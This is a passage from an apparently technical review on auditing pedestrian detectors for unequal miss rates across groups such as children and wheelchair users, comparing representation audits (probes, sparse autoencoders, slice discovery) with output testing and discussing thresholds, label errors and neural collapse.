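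Researchers have used learned features to find which topics predict clicks on headlines, without specifying the topics in advance. To find what predicts misses in a detector audit, testers would compute the features for each labelled pedestrian, rank the features by how much more often the detector misses people for whom they are active, and look at examples to work out what each feature means.

This amounts to slice discovery with features in place of clusters, and it needs the same correct answers. One advantage is that a person can have several active features, such as "child" and "bicycle", whereas most clustering assigns each person to a single group. But it can raise many false alarms. Testers who check 16,000 irrelevant features at the 5% significance level should expect about 800.

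#### Does a rare group get a feature?

The training objective suggests when a rare group would get its own feature. Suppose the activations for children differ from those for adults by a distance a along one direction, and no other feature covers that direction. A feature for children then reduces the reconstruction error by at most a² for each child and by nothing for anyone else. If children make up a share p of the data, the feature reduces the average error by at most p·a².

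The autoencoder has a limited number of features, so this one competes with the rest. A feature for a property of 1% of pedestrians needs a step five times as long to reduce the total reconstruction error as much as a feature for a property of 25%, such as dark clothing, because 0.01 × 5² equals 0.25 × 1². In the version with a penalty, recording a step shorter than λ/2 doesn't reduce the loss, however common the step is.

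The data may also contain very few examples. If one frame in 50 shows a child, and the child's box covers 0.1% of that frame, only about 100 of every 5 million positions belong to children.

If no learned feature is specific to children, the detector's representations of them would be reconstructed from features that children share with other pedestrians, perhaps one for small figures. The audit would then show that the detector misses small figures, which might well be the better description of the failure.

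This calculation is simplified because real features overlap. The experiments Peng and colleagues describe used text, so they don't show whether a group that makes up 1% of pedestrians would get a feature.

#### Different runs, different features

Even if one autoencoder has a feature for children, another may not. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work on this problem. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting values learn substantially different features, but Lan and colleagues found that the features as a whole still span similar spaces. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction.

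That is reassuring for common concepts but less so for rare groups. By the calculation above, a feature for a rare group also contributes little to the average reconstruction, so it could easily be one of the unstable ones.

Ghosh and colleagues studied how the amount of training data affects the features. They trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million activation vectors from three language models, and paired each feature from a smaller run with its closest counterpart in the largest. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features had a close match when the smaller run used 5 million vectors, and 29% when it used 50 million. Yet the autoencoder trained on 5 million vectors preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the one trained on 500 million. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't mean that another run would produce the same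 features.

They also tried choosing training vectors far from those already chosen, instead of at random. Reconstruction got worse, but in 79% of comparisons a language model could describe the features more accurately. This kind of selection might help a rare group get a feature, provided the group's activations are unusual, but the experiment did not test that.

An auditor should therefore train several autoencoders, keep only the weaknesses that reappear, and check those on new pedestrians. None of these studies of probes, concept embeddings and sparse autoencoders compare their findings about activations with the miss rates for children or any other pedestrian group. The experiments that connect what a model encodes with unequal performance come from medicine and speech.

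### The case against removing group information

Disease classifiers often encode patients' age, sex and race without being trained to, and researchers worry that the classifiers use this information to discriminate. One proposed remedy is an invariant representation, which has the same distribution in every group. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, examine what such a representation would guarantee.

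A model computes its predictions from the representation. If the representation has the same distribution in two groups, the predictions do too. A breast cancer classifier would then flag the same share of men as women, although the disease is far rarer in men. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the error rates e₁ and e₂ of two groups with disease rates π₁ and π₂ must satisfy

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂|

If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease, the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, even if a perfect classifier would otherwise be possible.

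A milder requirement is that the representation have the same distribution in each group among patients with the same diagnosis. This makes the error rates equal but can hide real differences. If the patients in one group tend to be more seriously ill, matching the distributions makes a severe case in that group look like a milder case in the other. Petersen and colleagues conclude that invariant representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

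The objection about disease rates mostly doesn't apply to comparisons of miss rates in pedestrian detection, because the correct answer for every real pedestrian is "pedestrian". If the activations had the same distribution for children and adults, the miss rates would be equal. But a detector could equalize them by representing adults as poorly as children, without making anyone safer.

#### What happened when researchers removed it

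In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested these arguments on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They removed half of the positive cases from one group so that the groups would differ more in how often the predicted outcome occurs. The table shows the gap in error rates between groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ordinary training and after training for each kind of invariance.

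| Data | Ordinary training | Same distribution overall | Same distribution within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-rays, cardiomegaly | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Making the overall distributions match widened the gap in error rates on four datasets and narrowed it on three. On the Dutch data, the best probe's AUROC for the group fell from 0.77 to 0.52, almost to chance. A tester who relied on the probe would have considered the model greatly improved, but the gap in error rates had grown sixfold.

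The X-ray results show that reducing group information can also help, but the best probes there still reached 0.62 and 0.64 after training, so the method had weakened the encoding without removing it. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier successes also came from partial removal. They recommend keeping only as much group information as accurate and fair predictions require. This is sensible, but it is hard to turn into a passing score for a probe.

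### How much of a gap is chance?

Before looking for a cause inside the model, testers should check how much of the gap could be due to chance. Lotfinia and colleagues define a gap as the best group's score minus the worst group's. This difference can't be negative, so chance alone makes it positive even for a perfectly fair model. To estimate the gap expected from chance, they assign every group the model's overall AUROC, simulate 2,000 sets of results with the real group sizes, and average the gaps.

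They did this for ten networks and 13 medical findings on 125,992 X-rays, which gives 130 combinations.

| | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap in AUROC | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| Median gap expected from a fair model | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Median share due to sampling | 41% | 22% |
| Combinations with a gap beyond chance | 79 of 130 | 116 of 130 |

They also checked 89 gaps that nine other studies published. Of the 53 gaps in rates, such as the share of sick patients a model misses, 40 were larger than chance would explain, compared with only one of the 36 gaps in AUROC.

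The same reasoning applies to pedestrians. If a detector has the same miss rate p for children and adults, and there are n children and many more adults, the average gap that arises by chance is about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For Faster R-CNN and the 71 children at night in the study by Li and colleagues, this is about 2.5 percentage points, while the observed gap was 26.5. For the 41 children in Brandão's study, it is about 5 points for a typical detector among the best 24, and the average observed gap across those 24 was 7.

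This correction suits testers who didn't predict which group would do worse. Testers who set out to check whether detectors miss children more often should use the signed gap, which averages zero for a fair model, with an ordinary confidence interval.

### Adding group information, or taking away task information

Lotfinia and colleagues then altered the representations. In one experiment, they chose a random direction unrelated to the disease. They shifted the largest racial group's activations one way along it and the other groups' activations the opposite way, then refitted the final classifier. For the network RAD-DINO, the AUROC of a linear probe for race rose from 0.866 to 0.942, but the gap in diagnostic performance stayed at 0.077.

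This is weaker evidence that encoding is harmless than it seems, because the mathematics nearly guarantees the result. In a fixed linear classifier, the change adds the same amount to every score in a group, so it can't alter the ranking within the group, and a group's AUROC depends only on that ranking. The gap could change only because the researchers refitted the classifier.

A miss rate depends on a threshold, so it can change even when the order of the scores doesn't. Suppose a detector gives four children scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and discards boxes below 0.5. It misses two of the children. If every score drops by 0.15, it misses three. The experiment therefore doesn't show that encoding age would leave a detector's miss-rate gap unchanged.

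Other results in the study also point to the threshold. When all groups shared one threshold, the median gap between racial groups in the share of sick patients detected was 17.7 percentage points. Using a separate threshold for each group reduced this gap by a median of 7.5 points and left the AUROC gap unchanged.

The comparison between networks is better evidence against the idea that encoding race causes the performance gap, at least for AUROC. Networks that encoded race more strongly did not have noticeably larger gaps. The median AUROC of the race probes ranged from 0.659 to 0.872 across the ten networks, while the median performance gap stayed between 0.069 and 0.088.

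In another experiment, Lotfinia and colleagues removed up to 256 directions that carried information about the disease, but only from the activations of the smaller groups. They call this entangling the group with the disease. On RAD-DINO, the gap rose from 0.077 to 0.118 and overall AUROC fell by 0.035. On a second network, overall AUROC did not change, apparently because other directions carried the same information, so the test was not valid there.

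A gap in ranking grew when the representation contained less information about the task for one group, but not when it contained more information about the group. The first result is unsurprising, since deleting information about patients' illness makes a model do worse on them, but the contrast is useful for audits.

### Weakening an accent

*ACES* (Parekh, 2026) tested the inner layers of Wav2Vec2, a speech recognition network, using 200 recordings from each of five accent groups. The network got 14.0% of words wrong for American speakers and 34.9% for Indian speakers.

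Parekh found eight directions in the third layer that together distinguished the accents, and then halved the activations along them:

h′ = h − 0.5·UUᵀh

Here U holds the eight directions, and UUᵀh is the part of the activations that lies along them. An accent probe's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.1%, but the gap in word errors did not shrink. Parekh suspects that the same directions also help the network distinguish speech sounds, so weakening them makes words harder to recognize.

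That explanation is plausible, but the test removed little information about accent. A probe still identified the accent 93.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five equally common accents, so nearly all the information remained in the activations. Halving the activations doesn't destroy information, because a later layer could in principle double them again. The result shows that weakening the model's representation of an accent doesn't automatically help the speakers with the highest error rates, but removing it completely might still help.

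In a separate experiment, Parekh added small disturbances to the recordings and measured how far they moved the activations along the accent directions. This movement had a correlation of 0.32 with the increase in word errors, compared with 0.15 for movement along eight random directions. The accent directions therefore mattered more than arbitrary ones, but they accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in added errors. Pedestrian audits should include the same comparison with random directions.

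### When erasing a group did help

The strongest evidence for a link comes from Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They erased age, sex and race from the representations of two chest X-ray networks using LEACE, a method that removes the group information a linear classifier could use. They then trained new classifiers and counted how often these misclassified sick patients as healthy.

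With the BiomedCLIP network, the rate for patients under 40 was 16.7 percentage points higher than for the largest age group before the erasure and 5.4 points higher after it. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Both gaps shrank in all three repetitions, and overall AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. For patients aged 80 and over, however, BiomedCLIP missed illness 2.7 points less often than in the largest group before the erasure and 3.5 points more often after it.

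Lotfinia and colleagues also tried LEACE, but it reduced the racial gap in AUROC by a median of only 0.012, about as much as the gap changed when a network was retrained from different random starting values. The two studies need not conflict, because LEACE makes the groups' average activations equal, which can remove a constant difference in their scores. That would change how many patients fall on the wrong side of a shared threshold but have little effect on the ranking within each group, which determines the group's AUROC.

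If this explanation is right, Askari and Golnari's result is more relevant to pedestrian detection, where misses also depend on a shared threshold. But age changes how likely a patient is to be ill, so it is useful to a classifier. It is an open question whether a detector similarly lowers its confidence when a figure looks like a child.

### What a probe result does and does not establish

A detector computes its boxes from its activations, so if it misses children more often than adults, the activations must differ between the two groups. The size of the gap sets a minimum for how decodable the groups are. Labelling every missed person "child" and everyone else "adult" gives an AUROC of (1 + g)/2, where g is the difference in miss rates. The best possible probe of all the activations the later layers use must do at least as well.

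For the 20-point gap between children and adults, the minimum is 0.60. On X-rays, even an untrained network exceeded that for race. A large miss-rate gap therefore requires so little group information that finding some is almost no evidence of a gap. A probe could also separate children from adults perfectly in a detector that finds both equally well.

A failed linear probe doesn't rule out that the detector uses subgroup information either. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, linear probes for race scored 0.502 after LEACE, which is chance, while nonlinear probes still scored 0.755. A detector's later layers are nonlinear, so they could use information that a linear probe can't detect.

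Testers have to change the information about age inside a detector and count the misses to find out whether the detector uses it. They could remove the direction that separates children from adults of the same pixel height, keep the rest of the detector fixed, and run the same images again. Removing random directions of similar strength would show how much any such change harms detection. If only removing the age direction narrows the gap in miss rates between children and adults, and it does so because the detector finds more children rather than missing more adults, the detector's use of that direction is a likely cause of the gap.

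A probe for "person" is more informative than a probe for "child", because it measures the information the detector needs. If the "person" probe recognises 90% of adults but only 70% of children of the same height, the backbone probably represents children less well. Developers could run this check before the detection heads exist, but it would not reduce labelling, since people must still mark every child and adult in the test images.

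## Which failures leave no trace in the audited representation?

An auditor sees only the people in the audit images, and only what the chosen layer retains about them. A detector can fail a group for reasons this information doesn't reveal, and the audit then finds no problem.

### Groups missing from the audit images

Clustering sorts the network's activations for the people in the audit images. If none of those people uses a wheelchair, no cluster can reveal that the detector misses wheelchair users. Probes, monitors and sparse autoencoders have the same limitation, and a coverage map gives no information about wheelchair users until someone runs pictures of them through the network.

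Such pictures are rare in driving data. The nuScenes recordings contain 208,240 boxes around adults, 2,066 around children and 503 around wheelchairs, according to *data card nuScenes*. The 503 boxes cover fewer than 503 people, because annotators boxed the same person again in successive frames.

The detection benchmark built on these recordings leaves out wheelchairs. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) explains that the benchmark merges similar classes and removes those with fewer than 10,000 bounding boxes. Children and adults are both in the "pedestrian" class, but wheelchairs and strollers are labeled "void". A detector that overlooks every wheelchair user loses no points on this benchmark, so output testing with its classes also misses the failure. Clustering does not reveal that the group is missing, whereas a tester who works from a list of groups will at least notice that the row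 for wheelchair users is empty.

Outside data is the obvious remedy, but it can have gaps of its own. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) collected more than 28,000 annotated images of pedestrians, many with wheelchairs, walkers or canes. The people pictured are graduate students playing these roles. They shared three wheelchairs and were recorded in one car park on one day, by a camera on a four-metre pole, far higher than a car's camera would be. A detector could do well on these images and still miss someone with a different posture or chair.

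Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* that wheelchairs also vary in frame, propulsion and appearance. Earlier datasets record only whether a wheelchair is present, so they made a test set of 467 images to cover different configurations. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) provides another dataset, mostly photographs of vulnerable pedestrians in traffic, but its test set has only 196 images.

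If testers have images with bounding boxes from an outside source, they can directly count the pedestrians the detector misses. A coverage check is more useful for footage without boxes, such as recordings made near a rehabilitation clinic.

### Groups the network maps onto another

In neural collapse, the last-layer activations of all training images with the same label converge on one point, and the points for different classes end up as far apart as possible. This tends to happen when a classifier trains for a long time on classes of equal size. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two points, measured from their common centre, is −1/(K − 1).

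The arrangement changes when some classes have more training examples than others. The final layer has one set of weights for each class. If the large classes are big enough relative to the small ones, the weights for all the small classes become identical, and the network gives those classes equal probabilities whatever the image shows. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) predicted this effect, which they call minority collapse, in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* and then observed it in real networks.

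This happens because training minimises the average loss over all images, while a penalty keeps weights and activations small. Separating the large classes lowers the average far more than separating the small ones. In one experiment, Fang and colleagues kept five or six images in each small class and added images to the large classes. When the large classes were 1,000 times the size of the small ones, accuracy on the small classes fell. Adding more training footage of common road users could therefore reduce accuracy on a rare class.

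Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, worked out when the small classes merge. Suppose there are k_A large classes with n_A training images each and k_B small classes with n_B images each, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The small classes merge if

n_A / n_B ≥ (1/k_A) × [1/(λ√n_B) − k_B]

With five classes of each kind, 100 images in each small class and λ = 0.005, the right-hand side is (20 − 5)/5 = 3, so the small classes should merge once the large ones have 300 images each. When Hong and Ling trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the small classes merged at about that point. With λ = 0.001, the required ratio would be 19, so whether a given imbalance causes collapse depends on the training settings.

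The formula assumes that the earlier layers can produce any possible activations. Hong and Ling concede that their theory only partly explains real networks. For example, it overestimated how much imbalance it takes before all ten classes merge.

*Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, 2026) proved that minority collapse also occurs in contrastive learning, which pulls similar examples together and pushes others apart. CLIP is trained this way, so using its embeddings may not avoid the collapse. But the proof covers only datasets with one large class and several equally rare ones, which are much simpler than CLIP's millions of captions.

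Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* that full separation returns if training averages the loss within each class and then across classes. The final-layer weights still coincide for classes without any training images, so in theory this reweighting can help a rare class only if the training set contains some images of it.

#### What a merger would mean for children

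These theorems concern classes that have their own label, whereas children and adults share the label "pedestrian". If a detector maps children onto the same point as adults, it finds both equally well. The harm comes when it maps some children onto the background. Their activations then resemble those of pavement or any other missed person, so the children don't form a cluster. The auditor can see that the detector missed people, but not that many of them were children.

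Minority collapse in the strict sense could affect a detector that has separate classes for wheelchairs and strollers, and the detector might then confuse the two. In nuScenes, adults outnumber wheelchairs by 414 to 1.

Output testing catches both kinds of failure, since the tester needs only the final boxes and labels for the group.

Defenders of representation audits can argue that collapse is rarely complete. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained ResNet-18 on the five labels until its activations had apparently collapsed. They then split each pair into two clusters and trained a linear classifier to predict the cluster from the activations. It recognised the ten original classes in new images with 93% accuracy.

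That recovery is striking, but airplanes and dogs look very different, the two were equally common, and the researchers knew there were two groups to find. Children and adults look much more alike, and children make up only about 1% of the pedestrians labelled in nuScenes.

Full collapse may also be uncommon in practice. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that it does not seem to occur within the usual number of training epochs on four standard benchmarks. Auditing several layers gives further protection, but the audit must include early enough layers, because Hong and Ling cite evidence that collapse can begin a few layers before the last.

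### Failures after the audited layer

A detector may miss pedestrians from a group that its backbone represents well. The best-known evidence that a final layer can fail to use good information comes from image and text classifiers.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied Waterbirds, a set of artificial images in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The largest of the four combinations of bird and background had 3,498 training images and the smallest had 56. An ordinary network classified only about 74% of images correctly in the group where it did worst. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same kind of network classified about 94% of images correctly for the bird type it recognised less well. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its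 final layer gave too much weight to the background.

They then discarded the final layer and trained a new one on held-out examples, with equal numbers from each group. The table shows accuracy before and after this change on Waterbirds, photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and two text datasets.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
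| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

An auditor who probed the original Waterbirds network for bird type would have found that information largely intact, and might have approved a network that misclassified a quarter of the images in its worst group. Counting errors by group would have revealed the problem immediately.

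Later work suggested that retraining the last layer helps less than it first appeared to. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested it on medical data and found that it can improve results for the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to misleading cues. Hill and colleagues found that the gains come mainly from the held-out data being better balanced across groups. When that data had the same balance as the training set, retraining brought no improvement. Although none of these experiments involved a detector, developers who want to repair one this way should expect to need extra examples of the group it fails on.

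#### How a shared threshold creates a gap

Suppose a detector gives every candidate box a raw score and keeps the boxes that score above 0, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.5. For adult-sized boxes, the raw scores average 2 for people and −1 for background. For child-sized boxes, they average 1 for people and −2 for background. All four sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

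The miss rates differ between the two sizes even though the features separate people from background equally well at both. People and background are three standard deviations apart at each size, and a randomly chosen person scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of background 98.3% of the time.

| Boxes | Confidence threshold | People missed | Background boxes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-sized | 0.50 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
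| Child-sized | 0.50 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Child-sized | 0.27 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

At the shared threshold, the detector misses children seven times as often as adults. An auditor who measured only how well the activations separate people from background at each size would find no difference. Lowering the threshold for child-sized boxes closes the gap but causes more false alarms. Output testing finds the gap easily if the tester uses the finished car's threshold.

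An auditor could also catch it by applying the detector's final layer and threshold to the activations, but that amounts to running the detector.

#### Overlapping boxes and tracking

Non-maximum suppression can delete a person whom every layer represents well. Suppose a child with a box of 30 by 70 pixels stands in front of an adult with a box of 40 by 100, and the child's box lies inside the adult's. The ratio of shared to total area is 2,100/4,000, or 0.53. If the threshold for duplicates is 0.5 and the adult's box has the higher score, suppression deletes the child's box. Testers can detect this by comparing the boxes before and after suppression.

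After detection, a tracker links boxes from successive frames. Suppose it accepts a new person only after three detections in a row. With miss rates of 24% for adults and 44% for children, and assuming independent frames, the tracker would confirm 44% of adults but only 18% of children within three frames. Tracking thus widens the gap from 20 points to 26. Neither an audit of the detector's layers nor a count of its single-frame misses would show the extra 6 points.

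#### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian.

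Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it did not use her earlier positions to predict her path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software finally detected the danger, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. The Board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety management.

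A test of object detection alone would have counted Herzberg as detected, while a test that required the label "pedestrian" would have counted her as missed. Neither would have revealed the discarded positions or the braking delay. A track test of the whole car with a dummy pushing a bicycle could have revealed both.

An audit of inner layers might have shown that people with bicycles fall between two classes, if the audit data had included enough of them. That would have helped explain the unstable classification but not the decision to delay braking. The crash shows how much can go wrong after the sensors detect someone, though a single crash is not evidence that miss rates differ between groups.

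### Information that never reached the network

A network can rearrange or discard what an image contains, but it cannot add anything about that particular scene. If Y is whether a person is present, X is the image and h is the activations computed from it, then

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I(Y; X) measures how much X reveals about Y. If a dark street produces the same pixel values with and without a child, the activations are also the same, and no audit of them can reveal the child.

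Most cases are less extreme. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shows a 1.1-metre child as 22 pixels tall at 50 metres and 11 pixels tall at 100 metres. Each position in the last stage of ResNet-50 spans 32 pixels, which is more than the child's height at either distance. An auditor who finds no sign of the child in that stage cannot tell whether the image lacked usable detail or the network discarded it.

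Running several detectors on the same images helps to separate the two. Liu and colleagues did this with seven detectors trained on their images of people with mobility aids. They counted people as small if their boxes covered at most 1,024 pixels, which would include a child's box of 20 by 50 pixels. Average recall for small people, which combines results at several overlap requirements, was 0.3% for DETR, 21.9% for Faster R-CNN, 47.0% for CenterNet and 54.4% for Deformable DETR. The images therefore contained far more information than DETR used.

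These percentages do not translate directly into miss rates, because a detector also had to choose the right category out of nine and draw an accurate box. If all seven detectors had failed, the result would also have been harder to interpret, because they might have shared a weakness. A LiDAR reading or a human looking at the same frame would then be better evidence of what the camera had captured.

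Poor results at night don't prove that the camera lacked information either. The nuScenes supplement reports that average precision at night was 55% and 58% lower than on the full validation set for two camera detectors, and 36% lower for a LiDAR detector. LiDAR supplies its own light, so darkness should have little effect on its measurements. Its drop suggests that the night scenes differed in other ways too. According to the supplement, those scenes contained very few objects, and barely visible objects are harder to annotate.

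Testers can also remove information from images. Ahmed and colleagues found that classifiers which recognised wheelchair types well in clean images did worse after strong blurring. The same technique could help testers compare detection of children and adults, which is difficult because children appear smaller in the image. Testers could shrink and blur pictures of adults until they match the children in pixel height and sharpness, then run the detector again. If it now misses the adults as often as the children, size and sharpness probably explain most of the gap in detection.

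Output testing counts these misses if someone knows the person was there, but it doesn't identify the cause, which affects the choice of repair. If the camera cannot resolve a child, more training won't help, and the developer needs a better camera, another sensor or a lower driving speed.

### People the labels leave out

If annotators cannot see a child whom the detector misses, they draw no box, so the miss is not counted. Annotators also overlook visible people.

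*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) compares the original pedestrian labels in KITTI, a German driving dataset, with a new set validated by several annotators. The original labels included 896 pedestrians and missed another 4% to 76% of that number, depending on the minimum height and how confident the annotators had to be that they were looking at a pedestrian. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), which also covers other objects, identifies 17,371 missing boxes in KITTI's training images, compared with 5,533 misplaced boxes and 829 wrong classes. Most of the errors involved small objects. Neither study gives results by age, but children's boxes are small, so annotators probably leave out children more often than adults.

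Missing labels can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a set of images shows 100 children, and annotators label 70 of them, leaving out 30 who are small or in shadow. The detector misses 28 of the labelled children and 27 of the unlabelled ones, so its measured miss rate is 40% but its true miss rate is 55%. The three unlabelled children it finds count as false alarms, so a developer who retrains it to reduce false alarms may teach it to ignore such children.

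Representation audits that rely on the detector's recorded errors inherit the same labeling mistakes. Slice discovery has no record of the 27 children. An introspection monitor is trained to classify a frame as error-free when the only person the detector missed in it has no label. If the training images have similar omissions, the detector learns to treat such children as background, which is the damaging kind of merger described above.

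Ordinary output testing also fails here, and activations may help. If the detector finds an unlabelled child, the detection is counted as a false alarm, but its activations are probably close to those of labelled pedestrians, so annotators can review such cases first. A child with neither a label nor a predicted box can't be found this way, so annotators have to search a random sample of whole frames again, preferably with LiDAR or neighbouring frames.

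When a detector keeps failing on one group, bad labels, poor images and a poor representation can all produce the same pattern of errors. In *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure called representational vigilance for telling such causes apart. They distinguish data insufficiency, where the available data cannot test the representation, from representation insufficiency, where the data are adequate but the representation fails to capture a relevant distinction.

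In one thought experiment, a classifier is 95% accurate overall but keeps failing on a small subgroup. The cause could be noisy labels, unfamiliar inputs, an unrecorded circumstance or a representation that merges things it should separate. The proposed test is to obtain verified labels, record the missing circumstance and compare the current representation with a richer one on the same held-out subgroup. The errors count as a representation failure only if they persist after the first two steps and disappear with the richer representation. If the evidence can't distinguish the explanations, the cause is left undetermined.

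Raynal and colleagues have not tested the procedure on real data, so it is a proposal about how to reason, not evidence that such audits work. Still, checking the data first, as it requires, suits pedestrian detection because relabelling a few hundred frames costs much less than training a new backbone. Without correct labels, a developer also could not tell whether the new backbone had helped.

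## Which approach finds failures first when the two are compared directly?

Few studies have compared different audits on the same model, and none has used a pedestrian detector. The closest evidence comes from studies of everyday photographs, chest X-rays and text.

### What people conclude from flagged images

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slice discovery helps people form correct beliefs about a model's weaknesses. They trained a ResNet-18 network to recognise objects in COCO photographs. The network predicts only whether an object appears in a photograph and doesn't draw a box around it, although the paper calls it an object detection model. For each of five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they used only photographs that contained the object, so every error was a miss.

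Three methods each supplied four groups of photographs per object, for a total of 60 groups. Domino clustered CLIP embeddings, PlaneSpot clustered the tested network's own last-layer activations, and a baseline picked misses at random. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 20 photographs from each of 12 groups, without knowing which method produced them. For each group, they wrote a hypothesis describing one kind of picture on which the network does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza", and marked the photographs that fitted it. Three students saw each group, which gave 180 hypotheses.

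To check the hypotheses, the researchers then used CLIP to rank the photographs by how well they matched a description, looked through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that actually matched. They required at least 15 matching photographs and found enough for 136 of the hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the same object. They also repeated the check in two other ways.

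| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Compared with all photographs of the object | With a different CLIP search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot (the network's own activations) | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino (CLIP) | 73% | 53% | 89% |

Domino beat random misses by a statistically significant margin in all three versions, but PlaneSpot, the only method that used the tested network's internal representations, did so in none. This doesn't prove that Domino's CLIP embeddings are better, because the two methods also cluster differently, and the gap between them was significant in only one version. Using CLIP to find the photographs for the check may also have favoured Domino.

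Hypotheses based on consistent-looking groups were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the methods look for errors, the problem that Plumb and colleagues illustrated with zebras. A search could return 20 missed pedestrians with umbrellas even if the detector misses people with umbrellas no more often than anyone else.

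The students also disagreed with one another. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, and for 30% they gave three different ones. A tester working alone may therefore choose a description that a colleague would not.

### Collecting the whole group first

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, cite the user study as a reason to separate finding a possible weak group from testing it. Slice discovery can suggest the group, but a tester should then collect every example of it, including those the model got right, and measure the error rate on all of them. They call this second step semantic slicing.

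SemSlicer works on text. The user enters a criterion such as "Muslim", which the tool turns into a yes-or-no question. In the most accurate automatic version, GPT-4 answers the question for eight sample texts, and a smaller language model uses these as examples when it answers the question for every text in the dataset. The question doesn't refer to the tested model's errors, so SemSlicer doesn't select texts based on whether that model got them wrong.

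The researchers tried this on 26 groups from four datasets that already recorded which texts belonged to each group. The automatic version had an average F1 score of 71.6%, so its groups contained many mistakes. It still flagged all seven groups on which the tested models did significantly worse than average, with one false alarm. One of the seven made up 0.5% of its dataset, or about 30 of 6,000 comments. The automatic version sorted 6,000 comments by one criterion in 13.5 minutes for about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers.

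These results show that checking a named group can require few resources, but all 26 groups had already been named. Choosing the right name can also be hard. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher then realised that the relevant property was a power imbalance between people.

Pedestrian images are also harder to sort than comments. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that CLIP labels many adults as young, so people would have to check the selected images before counting the misses.

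### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Gannamaneni and colleagues compared their search through named attributes with two slice discovery methods, Domino and Spotlight, using the classifier that often failed to recognise celebrities in hats. They used human labels to rank the weakest groups, and the first seven results of their search included the six weakest. Domino's first group held 64% of all the classifier's misses, which suggests that it had mostly gathered errors rather than found a property they shared. Spotlight's first group held 33% of the misses.

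The comparison favored the researchers' own method, because they built the ranking from the same kinds of attributes that the method searched. They acknowledge that the clustering methods might find weaknesses outside the ranking.

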